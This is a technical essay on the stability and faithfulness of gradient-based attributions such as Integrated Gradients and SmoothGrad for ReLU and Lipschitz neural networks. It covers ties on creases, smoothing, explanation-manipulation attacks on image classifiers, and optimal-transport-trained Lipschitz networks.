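The two programs compute the same function, but all the credit goes to the second feature in one and to the first in the other. Rounding doesn't break the tie because the computer performs the same operations on both features, so their values stay equal at every step.

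Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. They argue that Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the function's gradients. That is correct where the gradients exist, but on the diagonal the software uses values that depend on the program.

The result also violates the symmetry requirement. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they must get equal attributions. When this requirement applies, the path stays on the line x₁ = x₂, where a symmetric function such as the maximum can have its crease. Using ReLU′(0) = 1/2 would give (1/2, 1/2) for both programs, but it fails for others. For example, x₂ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) also computes the maximum but would give (1/4, 3/4).

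Completeness holds in every case, since each pair of attributions adds up to 1. This is because the Clarke generalized gradients obey the same chain rule along paths as conservative gradients do, a property that *Examples of pathological dynamics of the subgradient method for Lipschitz path-differentiable functions* (Ríos-Zertuche, 2020) calls path-differentiability. On the diagonal, the entries of every vector in the Clarke generalized gradient add up to 1, so choosing a different vector at every point would not change the total.

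The same is true of every ReLU network on a straight path. If a stretch of the path runs along a crease, the affine pieces on both sides agree with the network there. Their gradients may differ, but they give the same rate of change along that stretch.

The check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend therefore can't detect this problem. The attributions (0, 1) and (1, 0) both pass it perfectly, with any number of points. We could detect the problem by swapping the two features in the program or by computing the attributions with a different value of ReLU′(0).

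The theorems that single out Integrated Gradients also don't determine how to divide the credit on a crease. Other paths also satisfy completeness. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path gives each feature 1/2, but a path through (1, 0) gives all the credit to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only the straight path always treats symmetric features equally. Lerma and Lucas found other paths that do, because the symmetry requirement lets the path curve when the two features have different values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored uniqueness by adding requirements, such as that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius not change its attribution. But their results cover only cases where Integrated Gradients is defined.

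### How rare are such paths?

One can reply that a path is unlikely to run along a crease. Let F be Lipschitz, fix the baseline x′, and let Z be the null set where F has no gradient. For any fixed t > 0, the inputs x for which x′ + t(x − x′) lies in Z form a copy of Z scaled by 1/t around the baseline, so they also have measure zero. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every input x, the values of t at which the path meets Z have measure zero. The corrected theorem applies to these paths.

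The creases of a ReLU network, where the gradient doesn't exist, lie in finitely many hyperplanes. A straight path from the baseline to the input either stays inside a hyperplane or meets it at most once, so it can run along a crease only if the baseline and the input lie in the same hyperplane. If the baseline lies in none of these hyperplanes, the gradient exists at all but finitely many points of the path, whatever the input.

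But the usual baselines are not typical points. A black image has the same value at every pixel, so it lies on the line x₁ = x₂ for every pair of pixel values. A network that compares two pixel values can have a crease where they are equal. If the photograph also has the same value at both pixels, the whole path lies on that crease.

Equal values are common in real data, and often for a reason:

- On the path from a black image to a grey photograph saved in colour, every image is grey.
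- Two identical patches of sky stay identical when we darken the whole image. If their responses tie in a max-pooling layer, they tie along the entire path.
- In a table of yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0, with a baseline of all zeros, all the features that are present have equal values along the path.
- For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which all word vectors are zero. If a phrase occurs twice and the network keeps only its largest response over all positions, the two occurrences can tie throughout.

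In the text example, as in the sky example, a program that follows the first tied value gives one copy all the credit that passes through the tie, so a reader might conclude that the network ignored the other copy. Park and colleagues' count of ties in max-pooling doesn't measure how many attributions are affected, because a tie affects an attribution only if the score depends on that maximum.

So the reply holds for inputs drawn from a distribution with a density, but it fails for data in which features are equal by design. Moving the baseline slightly doesn't fix this, because the direction of the move can determine which feature gets all the credit. For max(x₁, x₂) and the input (1, 1), the formula correctly gives attributions of (0.99, 0) with the baseline (0.01, 0), and (0, 0.99) with the baseline (0, 0.01).

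### Inputs beside the crease

Paths close to a bad one can also cause trouble, even if the gradient exists along them. Lundstrom and colleagues show this with F = |x₁ − x₂| and baseline (0, 0). Take the input (1, 1 + e/2), where e is a small positive number. The second feature is larger along the whole path after the start, so F = x₂ − x₁ there and the attributions are

(−1, 1 + e/2)

Now move the input to (1, 1 − e/2). The first feature is larger, so F = x₁ − x₂ and the attributions are

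(1, −1 + e/2)

The paper has the two signs of the first attribution swapped, but this doesn't affect the argument. The inputs are only e apart, yet the first attribution changes by 2. With e = 0.02, the output is 0.01 in both cases and both explanations satisfy completeness, but the first feature strongly lowers the output in one explanation and strongly raises it in the other.

The ratio of the jump to the distance is 2/e, which grows without limit as e shrinks, so the attribution is not a Lipschitz function of the input, even though F is. The attribution is undefined only on a line, but that line separates two regions with opposite explanations.

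A crease in the function does not always make the attribution jump. In the first example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1, but for x ≥ 0 the attribution with baseline 0 is min(x, 1), which is continuous. As x moves past the crease, only a short stretch of the path has the new gradient. In the example of Lundstrom and colleagues, the crease passes through the baseline, so moving the input slightly across the crease shifts almost the whole path to the other side.

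A crease that narrowly misses the baseline is nearly as bad. Take |x₁ − x₂ − 0.1|, again with baseline (0, 0), and the input (1, 1 − u). If u is between 0 and 0.1, the path doesn't cross the crease and the first attribution is −1. If u is larger, the path crosses at t = 0.1/u, and the first attribution is 1 − 0.2/u. It rises continuously from −1 to 0 as u grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but at first it rises 20 times as fast as u. If we replace 0.1 with a small number c, this rate becomes 2/c.

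### When the attributions are stable

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that attributions are stable if the gradient itself is Lipschitz. Suppose every partial derivative with respect to feature i is at most M in size, and the gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. If feature i ranges over an interval of length r, its attribution is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

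M + rK/2

To prove this, we compare two inputs x and y with the same baseline. Their attributions can differ for two reasons. First, the change in feature i from the baseline differs by at most ‖x − y‖, which contributes at most M‖x − y‖. Second, the gradients along the two paths differ. At time t the paths are t‖x − y‖ apart, so the partial derivatives differ by at most Kt‖x − y‖. Since t averages 1/2 between 0 and 1 and the feature's own change is at most r, this gives the second term.

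A ReLU network meets this condition only if it is a single affine function, because otherwise its gradient jumps at the creases. We can replace each ReLU by the smooth softplus function

s(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz))/α

which approaches ReLU as α grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the attributions of the smoothed network then approach those of the original, provided that almost all of the path lies in a certain open set that covers almost all of the input space and in which the original gradient exists.

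This condition excludes paths along a crease, where the limit still depends on the program. Softplus has slope 1/2 at 0 for every α, so x₂ + s(x₁ − x₂) gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) on the diagonal. But if we write the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) and smooth both ReLUs, the outer softplus has slope 2/3. The product of the slopes is then 1/3, so the attributions are (1/3, 2/3) for every α.

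Smoothing removes the jump, but a close approximation to ReLU allows only a weak stability guarantee. We can smooth |x₁ − x₂| as s(x₁ − x₂) + s(x₂ − x₁). With α = 100, the error is at most 0.014 and the gradient's Lipschitz constant is 100. For features between 0 and 1, this bounds the attributions' Lipschitz constant by 1 + 100/2 = 51. The true constant is at least 25, because the first attribution changes at that rate as x₂ passes 1 in the example above. A smaller α gives more stable attributions, but they explain a function that differs more from the original network.

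We can also average the attributions over many random baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averages add up to the score at the input minus the average score of the baselines. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), suppose both baseline values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.1. They are equal with probability zero, so the result no longer depends on which program computes the max, and each feature gets an average attribution of about 0.47. The average also changes continuously near (1, 1), though very steeply.

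The baselines must differ in the tied features. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a method that uses training images as baselines, but if the photograph and all the training images are grey, every path still runs along the crease where red equals green.

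## Does a Lipschitz model give stable and meaningful explanations?

Rademacher's theorem guarantees only that a Lipschitz model has a gradient at almost every input. Stable explanations require a separate limit on how fast the gradient changes between inputs. Whether a stable gradient is also a meaningful explanation depends on what we want to know about the model.

### A bounded gradient can reverse over a tiny distance

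In a model with Lipschitz constant L, the gradients at two inputs can differ by at most 2L, but they can differ by that much even when the inputs are arbitrarily close. For example, the function sin(nx)/n has slope cos(nx), so it is 1-Lipschitz for every n. Its slope is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = π/n. With n = 1,000, the output stays within 0.001 of zero, yet the slope reverses over a distance of about 0.0031.

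A certificate for the prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Suppose a two-class model uses the sign of s(x) = 1 + sin(1000x)/1000. Since s is 1-Lipschitz and s(0) = 1, the certified radius at 0 is 1. Within that radius, the gradient changes sign more than 300 times on each side of 0.

Even a signed distance function, which gives exact certificates, can have an unstable gradient. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖, is 1-Lipschitz, and its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin. The gradient is (1, 0) at the point (0.01, 0) and (−1, 0) at the point (−0.01, 0), although the output is 0.01 at both points.

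Stability requires the gradient itself to be Lipschitz, meaning that for some K

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

Integrating the inequality along a step h also shows that the gradient's linear prediction of the function is wrong by at most K‖h‖²/2. With K = 10 and a step of length 0.01, the error is at most 0.0005, while a Lipschitz constant of 1 on its own guarantees only that it is at most 0.02. But, as we saw, a ReLU network has no finite K unless it is affine, and the same is true of networks that sort their activations.

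A saliency map usually shows only the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, and these can be unstable even when K is small. For example, f(x) = x²/2 has K = 1, but its gradient changes sign, from 0.001 to −0.001, over a distance of 0.002. If the gradient has length at least c, its direction turns by at most K/c radians per unit of distance along a surface of constant output. A useful guarantee therefore needs both a small K and a gradient that isn't too short.

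### Attacks on the explanation

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) adapted adversarial attacks to change the explanation while keeping the predicted label. It tested them on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. One attack lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the importance map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated importance in a region chosen in advance. Each took up to 300 small steps within an l-infinity limit. The attacks produced very different maps for photographs that looked the same, both for plain gradients and for Integrated Gradients.

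Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. Their program changes a photograph of a dog until its explanation looks like that of a cat, by minimising

‖map − target map‖² + γ‖change in the network's outputs‖²

where γ sets how strongly the search avoids changing the outputs. Gradient descent can't minimise the first term directly, because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece and so gives no direction in which to change the map. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and then tested the result on the original network.

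They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If that surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. For example, moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 0.01 turns the perpendicular by one radian, or about 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a softplus network, the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Their upper bound on the curvature is proportional to softplus's sharpness α, so it grows without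 limit as α increases and softplus approaches ReLU.

The bound suggests using softplus with a small α when computing the explanation. An α of about 1 largely restored the original maps. Attacks designed against the smoothed explanations were also much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 gradients per image instead of one.

### What averaging over noise guarantees

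Averaging a Lipschitz score over Gaussian noise always gives a score whose gradient is Lipschitz. Let f be L-Lipschitz and let f̄(x) be the average of f(x + σZ), as before. Then ∇f̄ is the average gradient that SmoothGrad computes.

To bound how fast ∇f̄ changes, we choose two directions u and v of length 1 and let q(x) = u·∇f(x). By Rademacher's theorem, q exists at almost every input, and its absolute value is at most L. The slope formula we used for randomized smoothing holds for every bounded function. As x moves in direction v, the average of q(x + σZ) therefore changes at the rate

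average of q(x + σZ) · (Z·v), divided by σ

This rate is at most L/σ times the average of |Z·v|. Since Z·v is a standard normal number, the average of its absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80. We can add up these changes along the segment from x to y and choose u to point along the total change in the gradient, which gives

‖∇f̄(x) − ∇f̄(y)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (L/σ) · ‖x − y‖

The constant can't be improved. For f(x) = |x|, the averaged slope is the probability that x + σZ is positive minus the probability that it is negative, and at x = 0 this difference grows at a rate of exactly √(2/π)/σ. The guarantee applies to the exact average. An average over 50 fixed noise vectors can still jump, but if only one noisy copy crosses a crease, the jump is at most 2L/50.

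Averaging multiplies sin(nx)/n by exp(−n²σ²/2). With n = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, the averaged slope still ranges between −0.61 and 0.61. With σ = 0.01, it is practically zero everywhere, which reflects how little the output changes over distances of 0.01 or more. But it no longer describes the function's response to a change of 0.0001.

This loss can be severe for images. Noise moves an image with d values by an l2 distance of at most σ√d on average, so the averaged score may differ from the original by up to Lσ√d. With d = 3,072, L = 1 and σ = 0.15, this bound is 8.3, far more than the margin of 0.34 in the earlier 1-Lipschitz example. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, we would need σ = 0.0018. The gradient's Lipschitz constant could then be as large as 442. Since two gradients never differ by more than 2, the guarantee would be useful only for changes to the image smaller than about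 0.0045.

The averaged gradient can also differ from the original, by at most Kσ√d if ∇f is K-Lipschitz. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) proves a bound of this form with a constant that depends on the weights. No such bound holds for ReLU, because when x is positive but much smaller than σ, the original gradient is 1 and the average is about 1/2, however small σ is.

Ye and Farnia instead study whether a network's maps stay stable when it is retrained. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test images. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range raised the structural similarity of the gradient maps, which is 1 for identical maps, from 0.163 to 0.227. The number of pixels that appeared in both maps' top 500 also rose, from about 57 to about 109.

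The two networks still disagreed about most of the important pixels. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, because networks trained on different images can rely on different features. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend little smoothing for debugging a particular network and more for learning about patterns in the data.

### Smoothing the model instead of the explanation

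Training a network with a smooth activation can make its plain gradient simpler, and that gradient still describes the trained model itself. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks trained with ReLU and with softplus in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measured the complexity of an explanation map by its average spatial frequency, which is high when neighbouring pixels have very different values. They used the change in this average caused by an explanation method as a proxy for how far the method departs from the plain gradient.

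On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the ReLU network's gradient maps had an average frequency of 0.390 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad reduced this by 0.104, to 0.286. Training with softplus at α = 0.9 reduced the frequency to 0.202 without SmoothGrad. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network changed the frequency by only 0.005, because its gradient maps were already fairly smooth.

The frequency measure can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because it ignores where the highlighted pixels are in the image. Shifting a whole map sideways and wrapping it around at the edges doesn't change its average frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues also report that ReLU networks usually train faster. They stopped training at a fixed accuracy for each dataset to make the comparison fair, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by using the smooth activation after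 full training.

### Measuring the stability of an explanation method

We can treat an explanation method as a function from inputs to attributions and consider its Lipschitz constant. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed estimating a local version by searching near an input for the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. This search may miss the worst case, just as sampling gradients may.

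Khan and colleagues instead proposed a probability they call astuteness. Suppose we draw two inputs from the data and they lie within a distance r of each other. Astuteness is the probability that their explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. An explainer that returns the same map for every image has an astuteness of 1, so high astuteness alone does not make an explanation good.

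Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, prove lower bounds on the astuteness of several methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their result for Integrated Gradients uses

λ = 3L√n · D/m

where n is the number of features, D the largest distance between two inputs and m the smallest distance between two different inputs. If inputs can be arbitrarily close, m is 0 and λ is infinite. On a finite dataset the bound is valid but weak. Suppose f is L-Lipschitz and has a gradient along each path. An attribution vector then has length at most LD, so two of them differ by at most 2LD, which is at most 2LD/m times the distance between their inputs. This simpler bound is smaller than λ, and it uses only the size of the attributions.

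Simpson and colleagues say that smoother networks have more stable explanations. For gradient explanations, this is true only if "smooth" refers to the gradient itself. The function sin(1000x)/1000 is 1-Lipschitz for every pair of inputs. But with r = 0.01 and λ = 1, its gradients at two inputs would have to differ by at most 0.01 for its gradient explanations to be stable, and almost no pair meets that bound.

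A Lipschitz score does make explanations based on output differences stable. Suppose the attribution of feature i is the change in the score when we set that feature to its baseline value. If we move from input x to input y, the score changes by at most L‖x − y‖, whether the feature is present or set to its baseline. The attribution therefore changes by at most 2L‖x − y‖. The same bound holds for each feature's Shapley value, because it is an average of such differences.

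In the earlier example of |x₁ − x₂|, moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99) changed the first Integrated Gradients attribution by 2. The same move changes the Shapley values only from (0, 0.01) to (0.01, 0). Their definition doesn't use gradients, so creases and the program's choice of ReLU′(0) don't affect them. But computing them exactly requires evaluating the score for every subset of features, which is impossible when the features are all the pixels of an ordinary image.

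### A loss that gives the gradient a meaning

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give the strongest argument for explaining a Lipschitz network by its gradient. They train the network with a loss based on optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The total movement is the sum of each share of the distribution moved times the distance ‖x − z‖ from its starting point x to its destination z. A transport plan specifies which points of class A move to which points of class B.

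Let y be 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The network computes a single 1-Lipschitz score f, predicts A if f is positive, and minimises

(average of f over B) − (average of f over A) + λ · average of max(0, M − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the classes' average scores apart, and the third is a hinge loss with target margin M and weight λ.

To see the effect on the gradient, consider the first two terms alone. If the plan moves x to z, then f(x) − f(z) is at most ‖x − z‖, because f is 1-Lipschitz. The difference between the average scores therefore can't exceed the average distance the plan moves points. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the best f makes these two quantities equal for the plan with the smallest average distance. For almost every pair in that plan, f must then fall by exactly ‖x − z‖ from x to z, which requires a slope of −1 along the whole segment. The gradient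 can't be longer than 1, so where it exists at x, it points directly away from z. Serrurier and colleagues prove that the hinge term can change the plan but not this conclusion.

If the classes are at least a distance ε apart and M is less than 2ε, the best f also classifies every example correctly. Starting from an x in class A, the score falls at rate 1 towards z, so it reaches 0 after a distance of f(x). No boundary point can be closer, because f is 1-Lipschitz. The closest point on the decision boundary is therefore

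x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

and the certified radius |f(x)| is exact. The same formula works for class B, where f is negative.

For example, let class A fill the vertical segment x₁ = 0 with x₂ between 0 and 1, and let class B fill the same segment shifted to x₁ = 3. The optimal transport plan moves every point of A 3 units to the right. With M = 1.5, the best score between the segments is 1.5 − x₁. Its gradient is (−1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ matters. At (0, 0.4) the score is 1.5, and the formula gives the boundary point (1.5, 0.4).

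Serrurier and colleagues interpret such a step as a counterfactual explanation, which shows how an input would have to change to receive a different label. An ordinary adversarial example also changes the label, but this step moves the input towards actual examples of the other class.

The result applies to the exact minimum of the loss, and real training data can violate its assumptions even at that minimum. Suppose class A is the single point 0 and class B is split equally between −1 and 1. The plan sends half of A to each side, so f must fall at rate 1 in both directions. Near 0, f equals a constant minus |x|, so it has no derivative at 0, the only example of class A. Rademacher's theorem allows this because a finite training set has measure zero.

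The loss also doesn't guarantee stability. If class A instead fills the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 evenly, the plan sends its left half to −1 and its right half to 1. The gradient then exists at almost every example but reverses at 0. The explanations on both sides of 0 are correct, since the closest boundary point is to the left of examples below 0 and to the right of examples above 0. Smoothing would hide this real change in direction.

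### How well the resulting maps perform

Serrurier and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary ones that had similar layers, using Fashion-MNIST, CelebA face photographs, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. The Lipschitz networks had nearly orthogonal weights and sorted the activations within each pair.

The fidelity test replaces random parts of an image, covering a fifth of it, with noise. It measures the correlation between the total attribution of those parts and the resulting fall in the score. The stability test compares the map of an image with the maps of random images within a distance of 0.3, or 0.15 for the last two datasets. The table shows the results for plain gradients. Stability is given as a rank correlation, so higher values are better in every column.

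| Data | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, Lipschitz | Stability, ordinary | Stability, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| CelebA, "moustache" | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The Lipschitz networks did better in every comparison, though their advantage in fidelity on cats and dogs was small. Their plain gradients also had higher fidelity than any of the five methods tested on the ordinary networks. But a rank correlation of 0.40 on ImageNet is low for images only 0.15 apart. The test also used random changes, which are easier to withstand than changes designed to alter the explanation.

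Serrurier and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is unnecessary for their Lipschitz networks because it gives nearly the same map as the plain gradient. The CelebA results support this, but the ImageNet results do not. On CelebA, the distance between the two maps was about 450 times smaller for the Lipschitz network than for the ordinary one. On ImageNet it was only 14% smaller, and SmoothGrad's fidelity on the Lipschitz network was 0.001, against 0.240 for the plain gradient.

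The explanations' agreement with people improved the most. Serrurier and colleagues used ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the important parts of ImageNet photographs. They measured the rank correlation between these marks and each network's gradient map, relative to how well people agree with each other. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.33, and their Lipschitz version scored 0.54. A version with twice as many weights scored 0.57, the highest of more than 100 networks. A ResNet-50 trained to match people's marks had scored 0.44.

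Agreement with people doesn't prove that a map is faithful. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a correct map should highlight the water, even though people would mark the boat. The BlockMNIST dataset provides a better test because the correct answer is known. Each image contains a digit and a meaningless block, and only the digit determines the label. Of the 2.5% of pixels ranked highest, 43.8% fell in the block for an ordinary network, compared with less than 1% for the Lipschitz network.

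The share was also below 1% for a network with adversarial training, which has no Lipschitz guarantee, so clearer gradients may come from robustness in general. On ClickMe, however, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.33, no better than the ordinary one, so robustness alone doesn't explain that result. The main comparisons changed the loss, the activation and the weight constraint together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

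The Lipschitz networks gave clearer maps but took three to six times as long to train, and accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on cats and dogs and from 75% to 67% on ImageNet. For the moustache label, the Lipschitz network detected 86% of moustaches, compared with 47% for the ordinary network, but it also wrongly detected one on 24% of faces without a moustache, compared with 1%. The counterfactual pictures were convincing for clothes and faces, but Serrurier and colleagues report no meaningful ones for ImageNet. The two-class theorem doesn't apply directly to ImageNet's thousand classes.

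### Can the gradient mislead about the model's reasons?

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that we can change the gradients of the class scores without changing any predicted probability. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same function h(x) to every score adds ∇h to every gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose two classes have scores 0.3x₁ and −0.3x₁. If we add 0.6x₂ to both, each gradient gives x₂ twice as much weight as x₁, although x₂ has no effect on the prediction.

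The altered score vector in this example is still 1-Lipschitz, so a Lipschitz bound doesn't rule out the problem. It only limits the size of ∇h to 2L, because the old and new gradients both have length at most L. We can avoid the problem by explaining the difference between two scores, here 0.6x₁, because h cancels when we subtract. The two-class networks of Serrurier and colleagues have only one score, whose sign determines the prediction, so we can't add a common function to it.

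A model's owner can also change the gradient without changing the output on any realistic image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem about functions defined on a surface, such as the set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel values. We can extend such a function to the whole space and freely choose its derivatives at right angles to the surface. For example, let the score be the average of one pixel's red, green and blue values. Adding 0.5 · (red − green) doesn't change the score of any grey photograph, but it changes the gradient from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.83, −0.17, 0.33).

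A Lipschitz bound limits the misleading part of the gradient. Let a be the length of the gradient's part along the surface and b the length of the part at right angles to it. Then a² + b² ≤ L², so b can't exceed √(L² − a²). For the average, a = 0.58, so b can be as large as 0.82 when L = 1. If the score were instead the sum of the three values divided by √3, a would be 1, and adding any misleading part would break the 1-Lipschitz limit. Using this bound requires knowing the surface well enough to measure a, which is much harder for ordinary photographs than for grey ones.

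Some explanation methods barely depend on the trained model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that certain methods still produced similar maps. A method that only outlines objects would pass a stability test and might agree well with human judgments. Plain gradients are less vulnerable to this problem because they are derivatives of the model. For the score w·x, the gradient is w, so changing the weights changes the map. Ye and Farnia note that SmoothGrad also passed the randomization test. A Lipschitz bound does not affect whether a method passes, because it constrains the model rather than the method.

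In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit for attribution methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For sufficiently flexible classes of models, such methods can be no better than random guessing at answering questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

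Two models can give an input the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when it changes slightly. Suppose each model has one variable, x, with baseline 0 and input value 1. The first computes f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2 to 1 at x = 1. Both give x an attribution of 1, but lowering x slightly from 1 lowers the first model's output and raises the second's.

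A Lipschitz bound excludes the second model if L is below 2. If L = 1 and the attribution is 1, f(x) = x is the only possible function between the baseline and the input, because the function has to rise at the maximum rate all the way. But the bound restricts the function this tightly only when the attribution is close to L times the distance from the baseline. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is about 30 from a black image in l2 distance, while a 1-Lipschitz network's scores for the two may differ by less than 1, which leaves the slopes along the path almost unrestricted.

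Evaluating the model directly can be a better way to answer a specific question about it, and a known Lipschitz constant is then very useful. Suppose we want to know how a score changes as one feature moves from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed. With L = 1, we can evaluate the score at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. Every value of the feature is within 0.01 of one of these 50 points, so we know the whole curve to within 0.01. With L = 100, the same precision would require 5,000 evaluations. The method needs no derivative, but it doesn't scale to many features, because a grid of 50 values for each of ten features has about 10¹⁷ points.
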